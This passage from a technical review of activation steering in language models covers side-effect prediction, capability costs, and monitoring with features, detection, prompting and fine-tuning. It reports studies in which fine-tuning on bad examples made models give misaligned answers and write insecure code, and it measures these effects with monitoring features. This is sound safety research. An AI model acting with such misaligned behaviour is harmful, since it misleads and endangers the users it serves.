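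Comparing the angles between steering directions is a poor way to predict how steering one behaviour will affect another. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict both results. Similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

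Ong and colleagues got better predictions by using probes for measurement instead of as steering targets. Using ordinary text, they learned a linear map W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of adding a steering vector v on that behaviour is (Wv)·r.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size, which depended mainly on how easily the other behaviour changes under any steering. These predictions can help a researcher decide which side effects to test, but the tests are still necessary.

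### Capability costs

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the behaviour. For each combination of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions within a limit. To allow for chance, the limit applied to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If no strength met the limit, Raj chose not to steer. With the settings fixed, steering then had to produce the intended effect and stay within the limit on new questions.

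| Allowed loss on each question set | Settings that used steering, out of 56 | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still had the intended effect, so most failures came from the loss of accuracy. Steering may not have done serious damage in all those cases, because with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per set, the confidence interval can take up much of a one-point allowance even when the true loss is close to zero.

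Staying within the three-point limit didn't protect abilities outside the three question sets. At that limit, accuracy on 64 school-level maths problems fell by 10 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose most where the edit was largest relative to the activation.

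A good rule is to set the change in behaviour that the application needs, then choose the target that achieves it with the least damage, even if another target has a larger effect. The damage tests should cover the tasks the model will be used for, such as maths if it will answer maths questions.

### When to use detection, prompting or fine-tuning instead

A feature used for monitoring should be chosen for how accurately it detects the behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model's answers to the test questions showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. A developer could use the feature as an early warning without steering with it.

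Detection is also a good way to form hypotheses, as long as an intervention tests them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents for each feature raised the activation of 21 of the 23. They then rewrote documents for three features as answers to questions, keeping the content and tone. Fine-tuning on these answers still produced little misalignment, and many replies were incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs from the same documents, fine-tuning on those worked better, with up to 10% misaligned replies. The documents' subject matter activated the features but was not enough to produce the behaviour.

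Prompting should be the first thing to try when the aim is only to change what a model writes. In AXBENCH, written instructions steered better than any single direction, and they don't require access to the model's activations or a search for the right strength. Activation steering is more useful when instructions fail, or when a developer wants to adjust the strength of an effect without changing the prompt.

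Fine-tuning may be better for a permanent change if good training examples are available. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, using 35 steps of four examples each. Training on correct code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Steering with the strongest helpful-assistant feature also brought misalignment below 1%, but this requires applying the edit every time the model runs.

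The two fine-tuned models weren't equally repaired. After longer training, the one that learned from health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Its toxic persona feature had become less active but had not returned to its original level. Detection can therefore still be useful after fine-tuning, to check for changes that a short behavioural test may miss.
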